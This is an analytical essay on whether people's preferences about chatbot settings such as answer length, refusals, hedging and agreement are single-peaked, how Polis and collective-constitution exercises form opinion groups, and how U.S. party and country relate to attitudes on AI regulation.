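Slider positions would be enough to compute a median, but not to determine whether the median level would beat the others in a majority vote, because that depends on how people rank the levels they didn't choose.

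### Does satisfaction rise and then fall with length?

Many people would expect satisfaction to rise with message length up to a point and then fall. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of earlier research, reports that short messages may frustrate users who want more detail and long ones may lose users' attention. It also notes that few studies had looked at length directly. Later studies mostly cover either the rise or the fall.

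PRISM comes closest to a within-person test, because each participant rated up to four answers to the same prompt on a 100-point scale. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on average. But the median answer had only 57 words, so most answers could have been shorter than the favorite length of even people who dislike long answers.

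Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, and those who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback rewarded it less. This could be because people have different ideal lengths, or because they always want more words but some want them more strongly. To see how different ideals could produce the pattern, suppose Ann's ideal is 100 words, Bob's is 400, and each person's dissatisfaction is the squared distance from their ideal. Going from 50 to 60 words reduces Ann's dissatisfaction from 2,500 to 1,600 and Bob's from 122,500 to 115,600. Both prefer the longer answer, but Bob gains more than seven times as much. To tell the two explanations apart, we need answers longer than Ann's ideal.

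We could also order each set of four PRISM answers by length and check whether the person's ratings have a single peak. But the answers came from different models, so they also differ in accuracy, tone and other ways. If people rated the answers only on those other qualities, and those qualities were unrelated to length, about a third of the rankings would still be single-peaked by chance, because 8 of the 24 possible rankings of four answers are single-peaked.

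*JudgmentBench* (2026) made a more deliberate attempt to separate length from quality. In its original comparisons, the output designed to be better was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, so a preference for quality looked the same as a preference for length. The researchers generated new outputs with a requested number of words and asked the original annotators to judge them against the earlier excellent ones. An advantage of this design is that the same people judged outputs before and after a planned change in length. But two lengths are too few to reveal a peak, and the paper acknowledges that its analysis doesn't fully separate length from substance.

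*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, gives some evidence that the preference for longer answers eventually weakens. People tended to prefer the longer of two answers, and this tendency grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then shrank. But the result pools everyone's choices, so it doesn't show whether each person has a favorite length. The researchers also suspected that some of the longest answers contained gibberish, so people may have been rejecting bad text rather than long text.

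What people say about length doesn't always match how they read. In one of the small studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants often scanned the longer answers for the relevant parts instead of reading them through, but when asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. A favorite length estimated from reading behavior could therefore be shorter than one estimated from ratings.

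The best length also depends on the request. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) uses prompts that are best answered briefly and counts anything beyond a minimal sufficient answer as excess. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), satisfaction rose with the length of the whole conversation when the question suited discussion, but some participants found direct replies more appropriate for factual questions.

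Word count may therefore be the wrong axis. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had annotators rate verbosity on a five-level scale relative to what the prompt asked for, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. This makes levels more comparable across requests, but the instructions describe the middle level as adequate and neither wordy nor especially concise, which could partly explain any preference for it.

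Most people quite likely have a single favorite length for a given request, since very few would like both a one-sentence answer and a ten-page answer better than anything in between. The evidence for this is mostly common sense and pooled data.

### Do people dislike partial answers most?

Caution is a more likely place to find valleys, because some people may find a partial answer more annoying than a clear refusal.

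*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 480 Americans each evaluated eight responses to requests such as how to light a fire without matches. The researchers gave participants either a harmless or a malicious reason for each request. The responses took five forms: a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, a vague partial answer and a full answer.

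On average, people reacted best to full answers, second best to partial answers, and worst to direct refusals, so average ratings did not dip at the partial answer. Compared with full answers, partial answers lowered people's positive ratings by less than half as much as direct refusals did.

The experiment could easily have missed people who like a partial answer less than either a refusal or a full answer, because each participant saw each kind of refusal only once and on a different kind of request. Nobody ranked a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer to the same question. Suppose a quarter of people would rate these three at 5, 2 and 6 out of 7, and everyone else would rate them at 2, 5 and 6. The averages would rise steadily from 2.75 to 4.25 to 6, even though a quarter of people like the partial answer least.

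Zheng and colleagues also wrote the partial answers to look cooperative while staying vague, without saying that anything was missing. Some participants may have taken them for complete but general answers. A response that openly leaves out the most important part could annoy people more, and so could one that gives the information but buries it in warnings.

People also rated explained refusals slightly higher, on average, than redirections. Zheng and colleagues describe the five forms as a spectrum from refusal to compliance, and redirection seems closer to compliance than an explained refusal because it at least offers related information. Along the spectrum, the averages therefore rise, dip slightly and rise again. Explaining a refusal changes how a chatbot refuses rather than how much it helps, so the five forms probably don't lie on a single scale. This is consistent with earlier research.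 *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which proposes a way to classify refusals, summarizes findings that people react worse to brief denials than to informative or redirecting ones.

A more basic limitation is that participants took the role of the person asking, who naturally wants help. They preferred full answers even when their assigned reason was malicious. People who want chatbots to be cautious are usually worried about what the chatbot will tell somebody else. The same person's favorite level could be full help for their own requests and partial help for a stranger's. Disputes about how a chatbot should treat everyone depend on both preferences.

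Caution can also mean how often a chatbot refuses to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each with an AI's responses. The AI refused zero, two or four questions, depending on the group. When it explained a refusal, it cited missing or conflicting information, not safety. The researchers thought occasional refusals might make the AI seem prudent and frequent ones might make it seem incompetent, which would put the peak at two refusals.

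The study found no peak in people's overall evaluation of the AI, which was about the same at all three refusal frequencies. People also didn't consider the AI's other answers more accurate when it sometimes refused. They were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they rated the wrong answers less accurate than the correct ones.

Although the average was flat, participants with a high "need for cognitive closure" (a strong desire for definite answers) rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than the AIs that did. Among other participants, the difference was too small to detect. This is evidence that people differ in how much refusals bother them, but not that anyone has a favorite refusal frequency, because each participant experienced only one. The highest frequency tested was 22%, so we also don't know how people would react to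 a chatbot that refused most requests.

### A peak in the average is not a peak in each person

Hedging is the only setting for which an experiment found the middle level best. Xu and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a language model helped people play the word-guessing game Codenames, medium uncertainty in its wording led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) found that among 404 people who answered medical questions, first-person hedges like the one in its title made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. The results are compatible, because lower confidence in a system needn't mean lower satisfaction with it.

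The Codenames experiment assigned its 156 participants to different levels of uncertainty, so the peak is in the group averages. Suppose half of people would rate low, medium and high uncertainty at 10, 7 and 0, and the other half at 0, 7 and 10. The averages are 5, 7 and 5, so medium scores highest even though it is nobody's favorite. The averages can even peak at the level most people like least. This happens if 80% of people rate the three levels at 1, 0 and 1 and the other 20% rate them at 0, 10 and 0, which gives averages of 0.8, 2 and 0.8.

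### Agreement with the user

Chatbots have a reputation for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If people always preferred more agreement, their favorite level would be the maximum. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to score how much responses agreed with the user's claim, from 0 (strongly challenges it) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). They then checked how often people had preferred the more agreeable response in Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses.

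| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In Community Alignment, choices were almost symmetric, which is good evidence against a general preference for more agreement among its annotators. Symmetry is equally compatible with preferring a moderate amount of agreement and with avoiding it. Suppose the responses have low, medium or high agreement and every pair of levels is equally common. If annotators split evenly between low and high, their choices will be symmetric whether they always pick medium or always reject it.

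| Type of person | Low or medium | Medium or high | Low or high | How often they pick the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at medium | Medium | Medium | Either | Half the time |
| Valley at medium | Low | High | Either | Half the time |
| Doesn't care about agreement | Either | Either | Either | Half the time |

A mixture of people who always want more agreement and people who always want less would also look the same. Researchers could learn more by reporting how often each level beats each of the others. If the medium response usually beat both the low and high ones, that would suggest single-peaked preferences. Even then, the result would describe the annotators as a group, because Community Alignment doesn't contain anyone's full ranking.

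There is some reason to expect some people's preferences to dip in the middle of the seven-level scale. The middle levels are clarifying questions, neutral replies and replies that omit relevant concerns. Someone who wants a straight answer might prefer both an honest challenge and a clear endorsement to any of these.

How much agreement people want also depends on whether the user is right. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable response led by 4.1 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim, but trailed by 7.7 points when the user made an unsupported claim about themselves. Chatbot Arena didn't follow the same pattern. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that differences in data collection may explain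 part of the contrast, because Chatbot Arena visitors pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may pay more attention to values.

### Why one person can have two peaks overall

If the level people prefer depends on the request, one setting for every request forces them to average over their preferences. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews user studies in which people set a chatbot's empathy highest for wellbeing and lowest for coding. Someone may therefore have a single favorite level of empathy for each subject but no single peak for empathy in general.

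A person might use a chatbot half the time for coding and half for studying. They want the shortest of five response lengths for code and the longest for explanations. The table shows two versions of how much they value each length.

| | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, coding | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Version A, studying | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
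| **Version A, average** | 5 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 5 |
| Version B, coding | 0 | −1 | −4 | −9 | −16 |
| Version B, studying | −16 | −9 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| **Version B, average** | −8 | −5 | −4 | −5 | −8 |

In version A, small departures from the ideal length cause most of the loss, so once a coding answer is too long, making it even longer hardly matters. The person would rather have the right length half the time than a mediocre length all the time, and therefore prefers either extreme to the middle. In version B, the loss is the squared distance from the ideal, so large departures are much worse than small ones, and the person prefers the compromise at length 3.

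The two versions give the same ranking for coding and the same ranking for studying, but their overall rankings are the reverse of each other. Even if we knew that someone had single-peaked preferences for every kind of request, we would still need to know how strongly they felt about each step to work out whether they had one peak overall.

The general rule depends on whether utility is concave. For equally spaced levels, a utility function $u$ is concave if each step up the scale adds no more than the step before it:

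$$u(k+1)-u(k)\le u(k)-u(k-1).$$

If the values for coding and for studying are both concave, so is their average, because we can add the two inequalities. The steps of the average can then change from gains to losses but never back, so the average has a single peak, or a flat top if some levels tie. In version B, the steps of the average are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Without concavity, the average can have a second peak. The coding values in version A change by −6, −3, −0.5 and −0.5, so they aren't concave, and the average falls and then rises, with steps of −2.75, −1.25, 1.25 and 2.75.

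Some common utility functions are concave only near the peak. The bell-shaped utility in NOMINATE flattens out far from the peak. Averaging two such curves gives one peak if their ideal points are close together and two if they are far apart.

A second peak can appear even when the two tasks aren't equally important. If the person in version A spends 90% of their time coding, lengths 1 to 5 are worth 9, 3.65, 1, 0.85 and 1 on average. Length 1 is the best, but length 5 is still better than length 4, so their preferences aren't single-peaked.

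Developers can avoid this problem with separate settings for different kinds of request, since our coder has a single peak for each kind. The more kinds of request one setting covers, the less reason we have to expect each person to have a single peak.

### When the best level depends on another setting

Splitting settings up creates a different problem if the best level of one depends on the level of another. In a study by Nahar and colleagues, the benefit of explaining a refusal appeared to depend on how often the chatbot refused. When it refused two of 18 questions, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance.

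Suppose a developer asks people to vote separately on whether a chatbot should refuse often or rarely and whether it should add warnings. A third of people want rare refusals with warnings. Another third want frequent refusals without warnings, because they think warnings are unnecessary once the chatbot refuses the risky requests. The final third most want rare refusals without warnings, a combination the other two groups consider reckless and rank last.

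Rare refusals win the first vote by two to one, and having no warnings wins the second by the same margin. The chatbot ends up with the combination that two-thirds of people like least. Each setting has only two levels, so preferences over either one alone must be single-peaked. The result is bad because people's favorite level of one setting depends on the level of the other, and separate votes can't account for that.

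### Preferences on a circle

If people do favor either extreme over the middle, we might still describe their preferences with a simple structure. Peters and Lackner (2020), in *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle*, join the two ends of the axis to make a circle. A person's ranking fits if we can cut the circle at some point and get a line on which the ranking is single-peaked. The cut can be in a different place for each person.

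If the five lengths are arranged in a circle, length 5 is next to length 1. The coder who likes 1 and 5 best, then 2 and 4, and then 3 has a single peak when the circle is cut beside 3 and laid out as a line. People who like a moderate length best have a single peak when the cut is between 5 and 1. In Peters and Lackner's example of choosing a vacation, some people have an ideal climate, while others like very cold places for skiing and very hot ones for the beach but nothing in between.

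The circle is a much weaker restriction than the line. With $m$ options, it allows $m\cdot 2^{m-2}$ rankings, because the favorite can be anywhere and each later choice sits on one side or the other of the options already ranked, until only one is left. That is 40 of the 120 rankings of five options, compared with 16 on a line. With three options, the circle allows all six rankings, so no rankings of low, medium and high caution could contradict it.

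Every ranking of three options fits a circle, including the rankings that produced the original cycle over caution settings, so majorities can still cycle. The median rule also has no equivalent on a circle. Peters and Lackner show that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility, which single-peaked preferences on a line avoid, applies even if everyone's preferences fit the same circle.

The circle still preserves a computational advantage. Peters and Lackner prove that when preferences fit a circle, a computer can efficiently find the winners under several voting rules that are hard to compute in general. One of these, Proportional Approval Voting, chooses a group of winners so that large minorities get some of the options they approve of. A developer could use such a rule to choose several presets for users to pick from, which would serve people at both extremes better than one compromise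 setting.

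## Do people fall into camps when asked what rules an AI should follow?

People can also vote on rules for an AI, such as staying neutral on political questions. If they fall into camps, someone's vote on one rule should help us predict their votes on many others, and few people should be between camps. Organizers of these votes often report two or more "opinion groups", but the most popular software for running them reports at least two groups however people vote.

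### How Polis makes its groups

That software is Polis, an open-source website that Taiwan used to consult citizens about regulating Uber. Participants see short statements one at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can also write new statements for others to vote on.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the program turns the votes into a map. The program makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes. Principal component analysis then finds the two combinations of statements that best capture how participants differ, and these become the axes of the map. The axes don't stand for any particular statement, as the University of Melbourne's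 *The Polis visualisation* points out.

The program then uses k-means clustering to look for groups on the map. It starts with a rough center for each group, assigns each person to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups, but never one, and keeps the number that best separates people from those in other groups.

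The map would therefore have two dimensions even if opinions had one dimension or fifty, and it would show groups even if there were no camps. Suppose 1,000 people are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and each person's position is the probability that they agree with any given statement. Sorting them into two groups would divide the line in the middle. The lower group would agree with 25% of statements on average and the upper group with 75%, which would look like a deep split even though people just on either side of the cut would be almost equally likely to agree with any given statement.

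The map's usefulness depends on how much of the variation in votes its two dimensions explain. If 1,000 people voted on 275 unrelated statements, two dimensions would explain less than 2% of the variation by chance. A map that explained 10% would reflect real patterns in the votes but miss most of what people disagree about.

We also need to know whether the groups are stable. Researchers could randomly divide the statements in half, form groups from each half separately, and check whether the same people end up together. Stable groups still wouldn't prove that there are camps, because the people on the line in the example would pass this test without the gap in the middle that camps require.

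In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) collected 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and found that the groups Polis exports cannot be reproduced from the votes. One reason is that Polis builds each update on earlier ones, so the groups depend on the history of the conversation as well as the final votes. Gelauff notes that official reports, journalists and researchers routinely lead with the number of groups as if it were a finding about the public, and recommends that organizers analyze the votes again after a conversation ends.

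### Two groups that agreed on most rules

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used a modified version of Polis to let the public write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 American adults took part. They resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but all had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or off topic, which left 275 statements.

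The researchers measured how evenly each statement divided people with a polarization index:

$$1-\left|\frac{\text{agree votes}}{\text{all votes}}-\frac{\text{disagree votes}}{\text{all votes}}\right|$$

The score is 0 when everyone takes the same side and 1 when the sides are equal. The median statement scored 0.25, which is an 87.5% to 12.5% split if nobody passes, so most of the proposed rules were not very controversial.

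Polis divided the participants into groups of 708 and 386, which add up to more than the reported 1,002. To find rules that both groups liked, the researchers multiplied the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. Polis calls this measure group-aware consensus, and the median statement scored 0.70. If the two groups agree equally, a score of 0.70 means that about 84% of each group agreed. With five groups, the same 84% would give a score of only about 0.4, so we can't compare scores between conversations with different numbers of groups.

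It is hard to tell how meaningful the two groups are. Huang and colleagues don't report how much of the variation the map explains or whether the groups are stable, though other researchers could check both because the votes are public. The average participant voted on at most 14% of the 275 statements, so averages filled at least 86% of the table of votes. If Polis had shown people statements at random, two participants would typically have voted on only about five of the same statements.

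Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements on which the groups lacked consensus. One would have the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers wrote both statements as part of a list of 21 to start the conversation, and had labeled both as potentially controversial. The disagreement resembles a familiar political dispute and may be real, but how divided the public looks depends partly on which statements organizers put to a vote.

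The agreement also depends on what people vote on, because they can support general rules without choosing between them. The final list tells the chatbot to be as helpful to the user as possible and to avoid encouraging unlawful acts. Most people can support both rules and still disagree about whether the chatbot should explain how to pick a lock. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. In the example of the three caution settings, everyone could vote for both rules even though their rankings of the settings produce a majority cycle.

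### Disagreeing with OpenAI and disagreeing with each other

OpenAI asked people about specific responses rather than rules, then used their answers to revise the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible responses to each. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

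On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. People disagreed with the rankings mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

These gaps are between the participants and the Model Spec, and the participants may not disagree with each other on the same subjects. If everyone wanted the chatbot to be more willing to write erotica than the Spec allows, the gap would be large even though the participants all agreed. The 80% average is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that everyone had the same preferences and the Spec matched them on four choices out of five, or that the Spec matched four people out of five on every choice and the fifth on none. OpenAI says that disagreements among participants matter and leaves them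 for future research. It also warns that GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the Spec, which could have raised the agreement.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released more of the data, including the reasons behind people's rankings. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the chatbot to stick to the advantages without moral commentary, while others wanted it to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women.

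Conflicts like this one don't necessarily show that camps exist, because only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it. Two opposite criteria with high ratings may represent just two people. The six criteria that several people rated would be better evidence. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that others could use the data to look for common profiles of preferences, but don't do so themselves. They describe people as divided over whether an AI should take a stance or stay balanced, be warm or direct, and refuse or engage. These three divisions could be one dimension or three, depending on whether the same people side together each time.

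The criteria predicted the group's preferences better than individuals' preferences. In a follow-up study, scores based on the criteria correctly predicted a person's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time, but they matched the crowd's average ranking for about 75% of pairs. As in political surveys, averaging hides differences between individuals.

OpenAI's rankings may be better than PluriHarms or DICES for testing whether preferences are single-peaked and whether majorities cycle, because several people ranked all four responses to the same prompt. Their main weakness is that only about 17 people took part for each prompt. Four responses can be ordered along an axis in 12 ways, ignoring direction, and even if 17 people ranked the responses at random, the best of these orders would fit about half of their rankings. Samples this small would also produce some false cycles.

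### Do countries form camps?

The Moral Machine, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, is the best-known attempt to compare countries' views on how an AI should behave. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The scenarios varied nine attributes:

- humans or pets
- more people or fewer
- passengers or pedestrians
- men or women
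- young or old
- fit or unfit
- high or low social status
- people crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

The researchers collected about 40 million decisions and grouped 130 countries by their average preferences into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. For example, the preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one.

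These clusters group country averages, which can look orderly even when individuals' answers don't, as in the World Values Survey. The visitors also chose to take part, so they may not have been typical of their countries.

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised a different objection in 2020. The Moral Machine made people choose which side to spare, even if they thought the car should ignore the difference between the two. When Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both sides equally, most people chose it for attributes such as gender and social status. Forced choices can therefore make agreement look like disagreement. If 90% of people want a car to ignore gender but must choose, they may split almost evenly between sparing the man and sparing the woman.

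Surveys of general values seem to provide stronger evidence that countries form camps. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) trained a statistical classifier on the survey answers of 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe to guess each person's country. The classifier was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

But we can identify someone's country from many answers even if country has little influence on each one. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say yes to each of 40 questions, and a person's answers are otherwise unrelated. We could guess which country someone comes from with about 90% accuracy by counting how often they say yes. Yet country would explain only 4% of the variation in each answer, so knowing it would help us very little in guessing whether someone supported a particular rule.

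These surveys also asked about subjects such as family and work, not about AI. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose between chatbot responses, and their country explained little of the difference in the values they preferred.

### Where party and country matter

In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 to rate how important four goals were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The last column of the table gives the estimated share of variation in ratings that country explains, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations.

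| Goal | Average, US | Average, Germany | Variation explained by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 | 8% |
| Preventing harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 | 1% |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | 5% |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 | 0.1% |

Americans cared more about accuracy and reducing bias, but even on those issues, at least 90% of the variation was within countries. Some of the gap between countries may come from the samples, because a different company recruited participants in each one.

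Supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany rated all four goals as more important than other people did. Across the two countries, people on the left gave higher ratings to accuracy, safety and reducing bias. The effect of ideology on ratings of the fourth goal, promoting positive social values, differed between the countries. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think the American debate is more polarized, but it is hard to tell from the published coefficient whether this goal appeals more to American liberals or conservatives.

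Women also rated safety about half a point higher than men did after controlling for the other factors, but gender accounts for only about 2% of the variation. These differences are mostly in how much people care about each goal. The average rating for every goal was above the midpoint of the scale in both countries, so we can't divide people into supporters and opponents of accuracy or safety. People rated each goal separately, so we don't know which one they would give up if two goals conflicted.

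People who strongly supported free speech gave higher ratings to accuracy, safety and reducing bias, although in debates about social media such people are often more opposed to moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think of AI output as speech that deserves the same protection. If so, disputes over what chatbots may say might not divide people the same way as disputes over what users may post.

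Party seems to matter more when people judge answers about politics. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 language models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans tended to see the models as leaning left, but Republicans saw a much larger slant. People saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

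People in both parties roughly agreed on which way the answers leaned, which is the clearest sign so far of a shared axis for AI behavior. But ratings of slant can't show whether preferences are single-peaked along that axis, because people may notice a slant and like it. Someone might prefer both an openly left-wing answer and an openly right-wing one to a neutral answer that avoids the question.

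People's answers are therefore likely to split by party when a rule concerns political content or slant, and perhaps when it concerns fairness between groups. Party has much less to do with whether people want an AI to be accurate, honest and safe. Country affects how important people consider some of these goals, but it is a poor predictor of what an individual wants. It is unclear whether party or country affects views on sexual content and conspiracy theories, because OpenAI compared participants' answers with the Model Spec rather than with each other.

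## Are public attitudes to AI risk and regulation partisan or cross-cutting?

Republicans and Democrats worry about AI in almost equal numbers, but they disagree about how fast it should develop, whom to trust to regulate it and how much competition with China should matter. Even on these questions, most of the disagreement is cross-cutting, meaning that it is within parties rather than between them.

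Several recent American surveys report answers by party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* combines surveys from March and June 2025, and Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* covers February 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026. Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters in May 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC.

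The table's last column estimates the share of the variation in answers that party affiliation explains, leaving out independents and assuming equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 0% |
| Protecting the public matters more than innovation | May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 0.6% |
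| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | Feb. 2026 | 74% | 61% | 2% |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI | March 2025 | 36% | 54% | 3% |
| The US should coordinate regulation with other countries | May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | 4% |
| Trust the European Union to regulate AI | March 2025 | 54% | 33% | 4% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb.–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 6% |
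| AI is developing too fast | Sept. 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | 7% |

A majority in each party thinks the government has done too little about AI, though the parties differ by 24 points. Knowing someone's party would therefore never change our best guess of their answer, so party's proportional reduction in error is zero. By the same measure, a single dimension scored at least 0.7 on congressional votes in the 2010s.

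The two widest partisan gaps are on questions that split Republicans almost evenly, with those who want more regulation slightly outnumbering those who don't. These questions are therefore both partisan and cross-cutting.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center calls AI regulation less polarized than other issues, based on a different question that asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. But answers to such a question mostly reflect what people think of the two candidates. It is more telling that 22% of people in each party expected no difference between them on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

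### Shared safeguards and divided priorities

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans held both views. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries like China, and Democrats were more likely to stress limiting harm to the environment.

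People readily agree on human control of AI when a question mentions no trade-off, but Democrats and Republicans sometimes agree even when it does. When a Fox News poll asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, 80% chose protecting the public, and the parties differed by only six points. The parties seem to split when a question about AI resembles an older dispute between them, such as environmental protection or working with other governments.

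The pace of AI development looks like a natural axis, from slower to faster. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, so the median American wants slower development. If preferences are single-peaked on this axis, a majority should prefer at least a slight slowdown to the present pace.

The pace of AI development that people think best for their own country may depend on what other countries do. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were nevertheless split over whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and Trump voters in particular wanted to keep a lead over China. Suppose someone's first choice is for every country to slow down, their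 second is for none to, and their last is for the United States to slow down alone. This person wants a slow American pace if China slows down and a fast one if it doesn't. Taking the median vote on American pace alone would miss this dependence on China, much as separate votes on refusals and warnings can miss preferences about the combination.

### Is the party gap growing?

The partisan gap in concern about AI had nearly closed by June 2025. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021, while concern among Republicans had fallen since 2023, so the near tie may just be the point where the two trends crossed. If both trends have continued, Democrats are now more worried than Republicans. Democrats were also more concerned about the pace of AI in 2026, which fits this, although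 that result comes from a different question.

The partisan gap in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively has reversed. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. The national figure rose only from 62% to 67%, so most of the reversal probably reflects who was in power. In 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI than trusted their own country, so their distrust doesn't extend to regulators in general.

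Changes in a question's wording can look like changes in opinion. In March 2025, 38% of Republicans distrusted "the U.S." to regulate AI. Eleven months later, 61% lacked confidence in "the U.S. government" to do so. The difference may reflect the wording rather than a sharp fall in trust under a Republican president, since people may trust their country more than its government and may not take "trust" and "confidence" to mean the same thing.

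The answer options also affect the results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly in February 2026, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% the previous September. But the AP-NORC survey had a "not sure" option, which 16% of people chose. Among those who gave an opinion in that survey, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly. We therefore can't determine from these two surveys whether opinion changed between September and February.

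The party gap has grown most clearly in attitudes toward AI companies. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. On the same question in 2026, the figures were 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats, while the national figure stayed at 59%. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar change in the Axios Harris ranking of company reputations, where OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

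This change may also have more to do with the president than with AI. Anthropic had a party gap of only one point in the 2026 ranking. Earlier that year, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow the products to be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A small gap is what we would expect if people judge AI companies partly by how well they get along with the president. But Anthropic is a single company, and the ranking had never included it before.

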